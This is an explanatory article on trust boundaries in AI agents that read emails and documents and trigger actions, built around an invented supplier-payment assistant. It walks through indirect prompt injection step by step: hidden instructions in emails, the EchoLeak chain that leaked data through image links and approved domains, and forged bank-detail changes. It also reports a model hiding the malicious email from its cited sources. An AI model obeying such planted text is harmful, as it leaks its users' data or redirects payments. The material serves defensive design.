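# Trust boundaries and concentrated risk in AI systems that retrieve documents and trigger actions

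## How these systems work and why a document can act as a command

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should follow. On its own it can only answer. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model lists the steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. Organisations have been removing this chore by connecting models to mailboxes, file stores and databases, and to software that can send a message, change a record or move money. The result is usually called an AI agent, or agentic AI.

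Such a system takes in text from many people, only some of whom have the right to direct it. A customer can send it an email, and a stranger can edit a web page that it later searches. Harm tends to arise when one part of the system accepts what another part passes to it without checking who wrote it or who authorised the action.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee types, "Find the date the visitors from Leeds asked for, and put the visit in the team calendar."

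1. The request goes to the *orchestrator*, the software that assembles the model's input, calls the model, carries out the tool calls it proposes and feeds the results back. The orchestrator is ordinary program code.

2. The orchestrator retrieves text from a *knowledge source*, which can be any store the system draws text from, such as a mailbox, file share, database, search index or website. The common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An indexing program cuts the documents into passages beforehand and turns each passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. A retriever then does the same to the request and picks the passages whose numbers lie nearest. Nearness is a matter of subject. Unless the developers add a check, the retriever will pick a passage whoever wrote it.

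3. The orchestrator joins everything into one input: the developers' standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the employee's request, and the visitors' emails. The *context window* is the amount of text that the model can take in at once, and people use the term loosely for whatever is in there.

4. The model proposes a *tool call*, a structured request to read, change or send something, which other software then carries out. Here it might be `create_event`, with a date and a list of people to invite. So far this is only text, and nothing in the calendar has changed.

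5. Something may stand in the way. An *enforcement point* is software outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call according to a fixed policy. An *approval gate* is a step at which the action waits until a named person allows it. Many systems have neither for a calendar entry.

6. The calendar software creates the event, using whatever account and permissions the organisation gave the assistant.

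7. The result goes back into the input, and the orchestrator calls the model again. The loop runs until the model produces a final answer or the orchestrator reaches a limit on time or cost.

The search in step 2 is often a tool call too, so the system may repeat the steps several times for one request, each time with more text in the context window.

Many developers connect the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, describes it as the de facto standard. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application is a "host" that runs one or more "clients", and the clients exchange messages with "servers" that offer tools. A client first fetches the server's list of tools, each with a name,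 a description and a format for its inputs. The model selects from that list, the client sends the call, and the result comes back for the model to process. (The NSA uses the word "orchestrator" for the MCP server. Here it always means the software on the host's side.)

Two details of the interface matter for security. First, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, states that there "should" always be a human able to deny a tool call, as in step 5. In a technical specification, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a product with no approval step can still conform. Second, much of the traffic is text from elsewhere. Whoever runs a server writes its tool descriptions, and error messages from failed calls also go back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again.

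### Whose authority counts

Every step in the loop contains at least one *handoff*, a transfer of content, requests or authority from one part of the system to another. The most important handoffs cross a *trust boundary*, a point where content or a request passes between parts with different controllers or different permissions. The calendar request crosses one when the visitors' email enters the model's input, because outsiders wrote the email. It crosses another when the proposed call reaches the calendar, because the model can only produce text, while the calendar software can change records. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts both among the critical boundaries and treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking before anything runs.

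Software that allows or refuses an action must identify on whose behalf the request is made. A *principal* is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts in that decision. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and hence the unit of accountability. The employee is a principal for the calendar request. The visitors are not principals, even though their words are in the same input. Their email is *untrusted content*, text that someone without authority over the task could have written or altered, wherever it is now stored. Saving the email to the company's own file share may make it look more trustworthy, but it does not change who wrote it. A carefully designed system therefore keeps *provenance*, the record of where a piece of content came from and what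 it has passed through.

A well-known failure occurs when software loses track of principals and becomes a *confused deputy*, a program that somebody leads into using its own authority for a person who lacks that authority. For example, a caretaker holds the master key to a building and acts on notes left in a tray outside his office. A visitor with no key leaves a note asking him to unlock room 14. The caretaker unlocks it, so the visitor gets the use of the key without ever holding it.

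The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a commercial computer service. A compiler there (a program that translates other programs) had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics in one of them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which authority applied to which file. He also noted that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

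Both observations apply to AI assistants. An assistant that only summarises its owner's email may be fairly safe, but it can become dangerous once someone adds a tool for sending email, even if the original code stays the same. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from five countries, describes a modern version of the story in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every entry carries the identity of a trusted agent.

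### Direct and indirect prompt injection

An attacker may need only a sentence to confuse a language model, whereas Hardy's user needed to know a file name. Prompt injection, a term from 2022, means supplying text that overrides the developers' instructions to the model. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who types a request to disregard those instructions. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker places instructions in content that the system later reads, and those instructions change what the model does. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on systems including Bing's chat assistant.

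The indirect form is more troubling for an organisation because the attacker needs no account on the system and the victim types nothing suspicious. Greshake and colleagues listed several ways to deliver the text. An attacker can leave it on a web page for a search to find, send it by email, or hide it in an image or in text invisible to human readers. A short first instruction can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

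Suppose the email from Leeds contains an instruction, in white type below the signature, to forward this week's calendar to an outside address. The retriever picks the email because it is about the visit, and the orchestrator joins it to the employee's request. The model proposes two tool calls, one to create the event and one to send the calendar out. The software carries out both with the assistant's permissions, without anyone having broken into the system.

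Sending the calendar out is a *consequential action*, one that discloses data, changes a record, spends money or is hard to undo. The chain from the white type to the outgoing message is a *path*, a sequence of handoffs that leads from untrusted content to a consequential action. A real system has many paths, and they tend to share parts. *Risk concentration* means that many of these paths, or the most damaging ones, pass through the same part or handoff. In this example, they all pass through the model's input.

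### Why a database can be fixed

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which security engineers have dealt with before. In December 2025 David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance is misleading and that the cure it suggests is unavailable. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes few of its staff's surnames.

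Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a website lets customers look up an order by surname, and a careless programmer builds each command by pasting the surname into the middle of it. A visitor can then type a quotation mark, which ends the surname early, followed by a command of their own. The database cannot distinguish the programmer's words from the visitor's and may carry out both commands. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with an empty slot and the surname separately as the value for that slot. The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a surname.

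A language model takes its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from those so far, so it has no separate slot for data. A developer can put a heading above the visitors' email to mark it as data, but the heading is just more tokens in the same sequence. Training makes the model tend to follow such headings, but nothing enforces them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be" and proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be repaired. He wanted to replace file names with references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it, so that the user's authority and the compiler's could not mix. There is no obvious place inside a language model to attach such a reference.

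This argument gives good reason to think that nothing in how the system works prevents an email from steering its output, but it doesn't establish how often that will happen. David C hedges his forecast ("very possible", "a good chance"), and the more hopeful view depends on that uncertainty.

### Whether the remaining risk can become tolerable

An assistant could be worth having without a guarantee against planted instructions, provided they rarely succeed. Organisations already accept spam filters that miss things and staff who occasionally fall for fraudulent emails. Planted instructions might fail often enough if models are trained to rank developers' instructions above retrieved text and clear marking helps them tell the two apart. Some evidence supports this. David C himself reports that Microsoft researchers made injection harder by marking the data sections of the input, and that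 even simple tags around outside text can help. In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, six agencies recommend a clear instruction hierarchy, training on adversarial examples and filters for injected prompts, though they expect input controls only to "partially mitigate" the common risks.

The comparison to spam falls short because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a planted instruction works once in a thousand attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand emails succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it wherever the same model runs, but earlier failures may show up in the logs and alert the defenders. Filters that look for known bad phrases are the most vulnerable, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

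The two views lead system designers to different first questions. Those who hold the hopeful view first ask how often injection succeeds. They pick a resistant model, mark the retrieved text, and measure the failure rate, repeating the measurement whenever the model changes. If the rate is low enough, they give the assistant its tools.

On the NCSC's view, the team should assume that the injection has already worked and ask what the attacker can now do. David C's answer is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. Protection then has to come mainly from deterministic software around the model, which limits the possible actions whatever the model proposes. He cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model which processes a party's information should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly to the example, the rule means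 that once the Leeds email is in the input, the assistant may do only what the visitors could do themselves, so it can't write to the team calendar as requested. The rule's author admitted that it would "massively limit" what agents can do, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. If the remaining loss is still too large, David C advises that the job may not suit a language model. The six agencies are stricter and would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

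Training and marking make successful attacks rarer and are worth having on any system. They are probably enough protection for a calendar entry that anyone can delete, but they are a poor basis for handling payments or customer files. A measured failure rate covers only the attacks included in the test, and attackers can try others. Where the action is consequential, the design should therefore assume that some planted instruction will eventually get through. The model cannot separate instructions from data the way a parameterised query does for a database. Some designs try to build that separation around the model by keeping untrusted text away from the step that chooses the tool.

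## Drawing the system and marking where trust changes

To keep untrusted text away from the choice of tool, a team has to know every place where that text comes in, which it can't learn by reviewing each part separately. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that an email with invisible instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant give away its user's data, even if nobody opened the email. When the user later asked for a summary of recent messages, Copilot retrieved the email with the others, and the instructions led the model to write an image link with confidential text inside the web address. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the text out. Microsoft has since fixed the fault. The weakness lay in the handoffs between the parts of the system. Schneider lists those parts (email intake, retrieval, the model call, the tool connections) in *Every Component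 Passed Review*, a 2026 conference talk, and notes that each had passed its own review.

### The supplier assistant

The example from here on is an invented company whose AI assistant deals with emails from suppliers. All its figures are illustrative.

The assistant reads a shared mailbox, attached invoices, suppliers' web pages and the company's internal contract notes. It can send email, request web pages, change a supplier's bank details and queue a payment. On an ordinary day it handles 400 emails and proposes 60 consequential actions of these four kinds. A web request counts as consequential when its address could carry company data out, as the image link did in the Copilot case.

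Several parties own parts of this system. The accounts department owns the mailbox, the supplier records and the payment queue. The purchasing department writes the contract notes, often pasting in paragraphs from suppliers' emails. IT runs the orchestrator and the assistant's service account, a login for a program rather than a person. An outside vendor hosts the model. A clerk in accounts releases the queued payments once a day, and no other action needs approval.

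### Listing the parts and marking the crossings

1. List every source of text, every store, every tool, every credential and every person who can approve or stop an action. Include text that no user sees, such as standing instructions, tool descriptions and error messages. *AGATE* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions as they happen, also counts the security software's own settings among the things to protect. For each tool, note what it can reach. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers, give nine kinds of resource to look for: files, system commands, the network, browser sessions, credentials, cloud services, code repositories, memory stores and physical equipment.

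2. Draw the flows between the parts. Security engineers normally use a data flow diagram. In the notation that *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes, rectangles stand for outside people and systems, circles for processes, pairs of parallel lines for stores, and arrows for flows. One page can show the whole system, with further pages for the complicated parts.

3. Draw a dashed line wherever an arrow crosses a trust boundary. *Secure human oversight of AI* also draws a boundary where someone has the right to intervene, which puts the human approver on the page.

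4. For each crossing, record who could have written the content, whose authority the action uses, what checks it, and what evidence remains afterwards.

5. Write down who owns the part on each side.

To change a supplier's bank details, for example, the model reads an email and an invoice and proposes the new account number, so anyone who can write to the mailbox could have supplied that number. The system makes the change through the service account, which is allowed to edit every supplier record. The only check is that the number has the right format. Afterwards the record shows the new number, the time and the name of the service account, but nothing links the change to the email that prompted it.

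It helps to phrase the check as a yes-or-no question. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, does this for each boundary it defines. One such question is whether a value is safe to pass to the program that will execute it. For the bank details, the question might be "Did this supplier confirm this account number through a contact we already had on file?" The format check can't establish that, so the team has found a gap.

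The bank-details change also crosses from one department to another. IT runs the software that sends the change, and the accounts department owns the records that receive it. IT may assume that the records system rejects bad changes, because the rules about suppliers are kept there. Accounts may assume that a request from an internal service account has already been checked. If both make these assumptions, nobody checks the change, and each department will find nothing wrong when it reviews its own part.

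An outside owner makes the gap harder to close. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a proposal for limiting the personal data that agents pass to tools, notes that a tool's operator is a separate entity with its own data policies, and that a single request may set off 5 to 20 tool calls. At that rate, the supplier assistant's 400 emails would lead to 2,000 to 8,000 calls a day, nearly all of them outside the 60 consequential actions. That is too many for anyone to assign responsibility call by call. A workable rule is to make the owner of the receiving part responsible for the check, because that part is the last place where software can refuse the request. The sending side should state in writing what it has already checked.

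Researchers have studied ownership less than hostile text. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 17 studied the boundary between outside content and the agent. Only 3 studied the boundary between an organisation and its operators, and only 2 studied the supply chain.

### One drawing for authority and one for content

In a single diagram of the supplier assistant, one arrow from the mailbox to the model would represent both the assistant's permission to read the mailbox and the flow of strangers' words out of it. These call for different controls, so Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, keep two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can flow.

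For the supplier assistant, the two drawings look roughly like this:

```
AUTHORITY
head of accounts -> assistant's service account
    -> mailbox (read, send)
    -> web (request pages)
    -> contract notes (read)
    -> supplier records (read, change)
    -> payment queue (add)
head of accounts -> accounts clerk -> payment queue (release)

CONTENT
anyone with the address -> mailbox -> model's input
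supplier's website -> model's input
suppliers -> purchasing staff -> contract notes -> model's input
model's input -> proposed tool call
    -> sent email, web request, supplier records, payment queue
```

The mailbox appears in the authority drawing as something to protect, because it holds confidential correspondence and the assistant needs permission to open it. It also appears in the content drawing, as a source of hostile text. Surapani and colleagues use an inbox as an example of this double role and trace prompt injection to it. A team with only the authority drawing would restrict who can open the mailbox and might think that was enough, but those restrictions don't control what strangers send to it.

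The email's sender appears at the start of the content drawing but not in the authority drawing. An incoming email, rather than an employee's request, starts the work, and the assistant acts on a standing decision by the head of accounts. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-formed system authority can only shrink as one party passes it to the next. A reviewer can check this at each arrow in the authority drawing. If the head of accounts meant the assistant to correct typing errors in supplier records, a service account that can replace any bank account number has more authority than she delegated.

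An assistant may also have permission to use a tool but not to move particular information with it. *AGATE* separates two checks on each action: whether it is authorised, and whether the material it carries may cross the boundary. The supplier assistant is authorised to email suppliers, but a reply that quotes a competitor's prices from the contract notes fails the second check.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) goes further and separates who can deliver messages, who can authorise an action, and who can trigger it. In its reimbursement example, a program may forward a claim that somebody approved a payment without having the right to approve or trigger the payment. The supplier assistant will often receive such claims. For example, an email might say that the head of accounts approved a new bank account this morning. That claim follows the same arrows in the content drawing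 as any other text, and it may be false or out of date. The approval counts only if she gave it somewhere the payment software can check. Two drawings can show all three relations if each arrow in the authority drawing is labelled with a verb, like the "add" and "release" arrows for the payment queue.

### How published schemes divide a system

Published sets of boundaries give a team a starting point, but they differ in what they count as a boundary. Chen and colleagues list seven interfaces, each between two things: user and agent, outside content and agent, planning and execution, agent and tool, the running program and its host computer, memory and future sessions, and the supply chain and the organisation. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, list eight zones for a healthcare system that gives medical guidance and draws on patient records: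 the user, the healthcare platform, external resources, the orchestrator, interaction with the language model, external communication, model management and data logging. A zone has several edges, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

Comparing the two lists is more useful than either number, because each list has entries that the other lacks. Chen and colleagues include memory, which has no zone of its own in the healthcare model. That entry applies to the supplier assistant even though it has no memory feature, because the shared mailbox keeps copies of sent mail and the assistant will read its own replies when it looks up earlier correspondence. If a reply quotes a stranger's instructions, the assistant can later read them in an email from the company's own address. The content drawing therefore needs another arrow, from sent email to the mailbox. None of the twelve defence systems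 that Chen and colleagues compared explicitly protects an agent's stored memory.

The healthcare model in turn has zones for model management and data logging. The model management zone is relevant to the supplier assistant because the vendor can replace the model without anyone at the company changing anything. The logging zone matters because the logs contain copies of emails and bank details, and investigators would rely on them as evidence after a fraud.

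Neither list has a separate entry for messages between agents. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes one among its five boundaries, and Schneider includes one among his five zones. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) lists only four boundaries: prompts, tools, data and context. The supplier assistant is a single agent, so it doesn't need a boundary for these messages until someone connects it to another agent.

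The schemes also differ on whom to trust. *ToolMinimize* treats the boundary between user and agent as trusted, because the user chose to use the system. Jing and colleagues consider it usually the first boundary exposed to attack. They differ because *ToolMinimize* is meant to protect the user's privacy, while Jing and colleagues count users who try to take control among the threats. Anyone who sends an email can set the supplier assistant to work, so the less trusting view fits it. Before adopting a scheme's labels, a team should check whose interests the scheme was designed to protect.

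### Two assumptions to test

Nagaraja and Bahsi treat every flow between zones as a potential attack path and assume that flows inside a zone are secure, because the parts of a zone trust one another. Without a rule like this, every exchange between two pieces of code would need its own record.

The assumption fails when text from outsiders keeps moving through the system after it crosses a trust boundary. The orchestrator in the healthcare model contains a planner, an executor that starts actions, and a data pipeline that stores intermediate results. Suppose the supplier assistant has the same layout and receives a forged invoice. The planner writes a summary in which the supplier has changed banks, the pipeline stores it, and the executor acts on it. Only the invoice's arrival crosses a boundary. The summary looks like the system's own work to the executor, although a forger supplied its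 content. Nagaraja and Bahsi would probably catch some of these cases in their next step, which traces attacks through several components and scores them, but a team that stops at the drawing would miss them. The team can keep the assumption for internal flows that carry no untrusted content, but it should record the others even when both ends belong to the same program.

The other assumption is that the documents in a company's own store are safe to believe. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat web pages, uploads and emails as hostile, in contrast to "vetted access-controlled corpora". They place the company's document index in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. Yet their survey also describes attackers planting documents in such an index. These statements are compatible if "trusted" means that the system depends on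 the index. That dependence is a good reason to protect the index, but it doesn't show that the documents in it are safe to believe.

For the contract notes, access control on the file share establishes which employee saved a note, but not who wrote a paragraph that the employee pasted in from a supplier's email. The content drawing therefore has an arrow from the suppliers through the purchasing staff to the notes. If purchasing pasted in nothing from outside and only a few named people could save notes, it would be reasonable to treat the notes as the company's own words. File permissions look the same whether or not staff paste in outside text, so the team has to ask the people who write the notes.

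### Using the OWASP lists to find what is missing

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for ranked lists of software risks, has published two lists that a system like the supplier assistant needs. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025) came out on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. A new *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (OWASP, 2026) followed in August 2026 and covers the language model as a component inside an application.

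A reader can check the drawings against a list of risks by finding where each risk would occur. If a risk has no place in the drawings, either the system lacks the feature it depends on or the drawings are incomplete. The table below applies this check to the agentic list, using the risk names from Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*.

| Risk in the agentic list | Place in the supplier assistant |
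|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Emails, invoices, web pages and notes entering the model's input |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The four tools that act |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The service account, which can edit every supplier record |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missing: descriptions and updates from the makers of the tools |
| Unexpected code execution | Missing: the program that opens attached invoices |
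| Memory and context poisoning | Contract notes, and the assistant's own sent mail |
| Insecure communication between agents | None, because there is one agent |
| Cascading failures | A wrong bank record that every later payment uses |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | The clerk who releases payments |
| Rogue agents | Missing: the person who can switch the assistant off |

The language-model list overlaps with this one but adds some items. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the first seven as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption of computing resources, and misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context, flaws in the vectors (the lists of numbers used for retrieval), and poor handling of the model's output. Hidden context means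 the standing instructions, tool descriptions and policies that the model receives and users don't see. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this text and to keep passwords out of it. Flaws in the vectors matter because a search index is a separate store from the documents behind it and may expose text to people who could not open the originals.

Two entries describe harm that needs no attacker. A faulty loop could run up a large bill (unbounded consumption), or the model could misread an invoice and queue the wrong amount (misinformation). A drawing of trust boundaries is a poor tool for finding such failures, so the team should note them separately.

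Prompt injection ranks first because of practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, though the count would also be low if such attacks were rare or if victims didn't recognise them. The evidence is more consistent for excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. That risk rose from sixth place to third, and in the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the one on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

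Schneider calls the agentic list without a division into zones "a checklist with no map". Even a ranking based on perfect data would describe many organisations at once, so the supplier company couldn't use it to find out whether its weakest point is the mailbox or the contract notes, or how a problem in one leads to a loss in the other.

### The boundary table

Here is the company's corrected table for the assistant as first built. "Any source" means anyone who could have written text in the model's input.

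| Crossing | Who could have written it | Authority used | Check | Evidence left | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and invoices into the model's input | Anyone with the address | Service account, to read mail | Spam and virus filter | Stored message | Accounts, IT |
| Sent mail back into the input | Any source quoted in a reply | Service account, to read mail | None | Stored message, under the company's address | Accounts, IT |
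| Web pages into the input | The supplier, or an intruder on its site | Service account, to request pages | None | Address and time, without the page's text | Supplier, IT |
| Contract notes into the input | Purchasing staff, and suppliers they quote | Service account, to read notes | Staff login to save a note | Name of the last person to save it | Purchasing, IT |
| Tool descriptions and updates into the input | Makers of the tools | IT administrator, to install them | Review at installation only | Version number | Tool makers, IT |
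| Input to the model, and its proposals back | Any source | Company's account with the vendor | Format of the proposed call | Log of calls | IT, model vendor |
| Outgoing email | Any source | Service account, to send as the company | None | Sent copy | IT, accounts |
| Outgoing web request | Any source | Service account, to request pages | None | Address and time | IT, outside site |
| Change of bank details | Any source | Service account, to edit any supplier | Format of the number | New number, time, service account's name | IT, accounts |
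| Payment into the queue | Any source | Service account, to add payments | Clerk sees supplier's name and amount | Queue entry and clerk's name | IT, accounts |

The second and third columns together show that, in the four rows for outgoing actions, outsiders may have supplied the content while the company supplies the authority. Hardy's compiler was in the same position. Three of those rows have no check beyond the format of a number. These three are also the easiest to check thoroughly, because they account for 60 events a day, compared with 400 incoming emails.

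The table has to change with the system. A new tool adds at least one row, and a wider permission alters the authority column.

The clerk's check in the payment row depends on the row above it, although the payment row looks like the best protected of the four because a person sees every entry. The clerk sees the supplier's name and the amount, but the account number comes from the supplier record, where the software checks only the number's format. If a forged email has already changed that record, a genuine invoice will produce a payment with the right name and amount but the wrong account.

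## Finding the paths where risk accumulates

The accounts clerk would release that payment because her check relies on a record that nobody has properly verified. The 2025 attack on Copilot exploited the same kind of reliance over a longer chain. Its finders named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing its servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports no evidence that anyone used it against a real organisation.

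### EchoLeak, handoff by handoff

The attacker could only send an email and wait for an employee to ask Copilot an ordinary question. There were six handoffs between the email and the stolen data.

1. The email arrived in the mailbox. Microsoft had a classifier there, a program that sorts text into suspicious and harmless, to catch planted instructions. It worked on the assumption that instructions meant for a model look different from a message to a person. The attacker's email read like a message to a person, so the classifier passed it.

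2. Copilot retrieved the email into the model's input. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and the email met that condition because it was in her own mailbox. Retrieval picks text by subject, and Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, points out that the email covered several subjects that staff were likely to ask about. The assumption was that relevant text in an employee's mailbox is fit to sit beside her confidential files.

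3. The model wrote its answer. If the classifier had removed everything hostile, it would have been safe to let the model draw on all of its input alike. But the email was still there, and the model followed it, picking out confidential details and building them into a web address. It also left the email out of its account of where the answer came from, because the email had asked for that. An employee who checked the sources would have found nothing wrong.

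4. The answer went to the employee's screen. A filter removed links to outside sites, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link, while the display software also accepted another. Anything the filter overlooked therefore became a working link. At this point the attacker still needed the employee to click.

5. The browser loaded an image whose address held the data, without waiting for a click. Microsoft had limited images to a list of approved domains, on the assumption that a request to an approved domain stays there. The list included a service belonging to Microsoft Teams.

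6. The Teams service passed the request on. It would fetch an outside address on request, so it fetched the attacker's, with the confidential details inside. The service was a confused deputy, because its place on the approved list served somebody who had no such place.

Each control made one narrow check on whatever had just reached it. The classifier checked whether the text looked like an attack, the permission check whether the employee could read it, and the browser rule whether the domain was approved. None of them could determine whether an outsider's text was causing confidential data to leave, because after the third handoff nothing recorded that an outsider had influenced the answer. The link filter contained an ordinary mistake, but the other controls could have worked as designed and still let the data out.

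### The same input with other exits

EchoLeak was probably not the first known case of a prompt injection causing a concrete leak from a production system, although Reddy and Gujral describe it that way. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 earlier cases of the same kind of theft, in products from ChatGPT to Slack, between April 2023 and February 2025. Willison says the vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit the data left through. Such fixes leave the first three handoffs unchanged.

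Later Copilot flaws fit this history. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which chained three weaknesses. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that, unlike EchoLeak, begins with one click on a link, but it sent data out in much the same way. TechRadar reported that the data got past the browser's list of approved domains because Bing, Microsoft's search engine, made the outside request.

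ReLeak, found by the same team as EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, is closer still. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the team published three attack chains in December 2026. Each began with an email, needed no click, and worked independently of the others. In one, the data left through Bing, and in another, through background software that opened documents Copilot had created. The third used Copilot's tool for running code, which was supposed to have no access to the outside network. Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the approved-domain rule restricted the browser but not Microsoft's other services.

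These three chains had separate exits but shared one entry, the outsider's email in the model's input. It makes sense to look for the shared part first, because a defender who closes exits has to find all of them, including those in services that other teams run.

### Two quick screens

Two published rules of thumb let a team check a design for dangerous combinations before tracing individual paths. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send the data outside the system. An attacker who can get text into a system with all three can probably steal its private data. Copilot had all three, and so does the supplier assistant, which reads confidential contract notes and strangers' emails and can send email and request web pages.

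Suppose the company responds by removing the assistant's ability to send email and make web requests. The assistant now passes Willison's test because the third element is gone. But a forged email can still cause it to replace a supplier's account number, and the company will then pay the forger even though no confidential data has left. Willison's test is sound for data theft, which is what he wrote it for, but a team that treated a pass as general clearance would leave its most expensive path open.

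Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Its three properties are:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" covers any lasting change, such as an edited record. Meta's rule is that an agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session, where a new session means an empty context window. An agent that needs all three must be supervised through human approval or another reliable check. The rule applies to changing bank details based on an email, which involves all three properties but isn't covered by the trifecta.

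Meta uses an example email assistant to show that dropping any one property would stop an attack. The supplier assistant has fewer options. It can't drop [A] by reading only mail from trusted senders, because its job is to handle outside mail. That job also requires the supplier records and contract notes that give it [B]. The remaining options are to restrict its actions or have a person approve them.

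In *New prompt injection papers*, a post of November 2025, Willison objected that the rule accepts [A] with [C] even though the pair can do harm with no private data involved. Suppose a simpler assistant reads messages from a public web form and keeps the delivery instructions on the company's website up to date. Everything it handles is public, but a stranger could still get it to change the delivery address and send a supplier's lorry to the wrong warehouse. Meta could fairly reply that a page which directs lorries is a sensitive system and counts under [B]. On that reading the rule works, but to settle [B] the team has to work out what harm a wrong change could do, rather than just check whether the data is confidential, and that is most of the analysis a quick screen was meant to avoid.

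The exception for human approval leaves another gap. The payment queue satisfies the rule because the clerk releases every payment, yet she never sees the account number. Meta warns about users who confirm without reading, but in this case even a clerk who reads carefully would approve the wrong payment.

Dividing work into sessions can also hide a path. One session might read suppliers' emails and write summaries into the contract notes, with no access to anything private. The next might read only those notes and edit supplier records. Each session has two properties, but the notes carry an outsider's text from the first to the second. Meta's example of a coding agent suggests filtering sources by who originally wrote them. This works only if the notes record the original writer, but the supplier company's notes record only who last saved them.

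A design that fails either screen needs attention. Passing is much less informative, because both screens describe a whole system by three properties, while losses depend on particular routes through it.

### Counting the pairs

To choose what to change, the company needs to know which sources can reach which actions. The supplier assistant has four sources: the mailbox, attached invoices, suppliers' web pages and the contract notes. It has four consequential actions: sending an email, requesting a web page, changing bank details and queueing a payment. All the text goes into one input, and the model proposes every action from that input. Any source can therefore influence any action, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 source-action pairs. (Tool descriptions would make a fifth source and bring the total to 20. They're left out here because their authors are the tool makers rather than suppliers or strangers.)

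Suppose the company stops taking bank details from correspondence. A supplier who changes banks fills in a form, someone in accounts confirms the change through a contact already on file, and ordinary software copies the new details into the supplier record. The model can no longer propose the change, so the four pairs that ended in a change of bank details disappear, leaving 12.

Four in sixteen understates the form's benefit. The four payment pairs remain, since a forged invoice can still put a payment in the queue, but they are less harmful because the money now goes to the account the real supplier confirmed, and the company can ask for it back. The form doesn't help against a real supplier who inflates an invoice. It also creates a new route through anyone who can falsely confirm a form, though an attacker can't use that route by persuading the model with an email.

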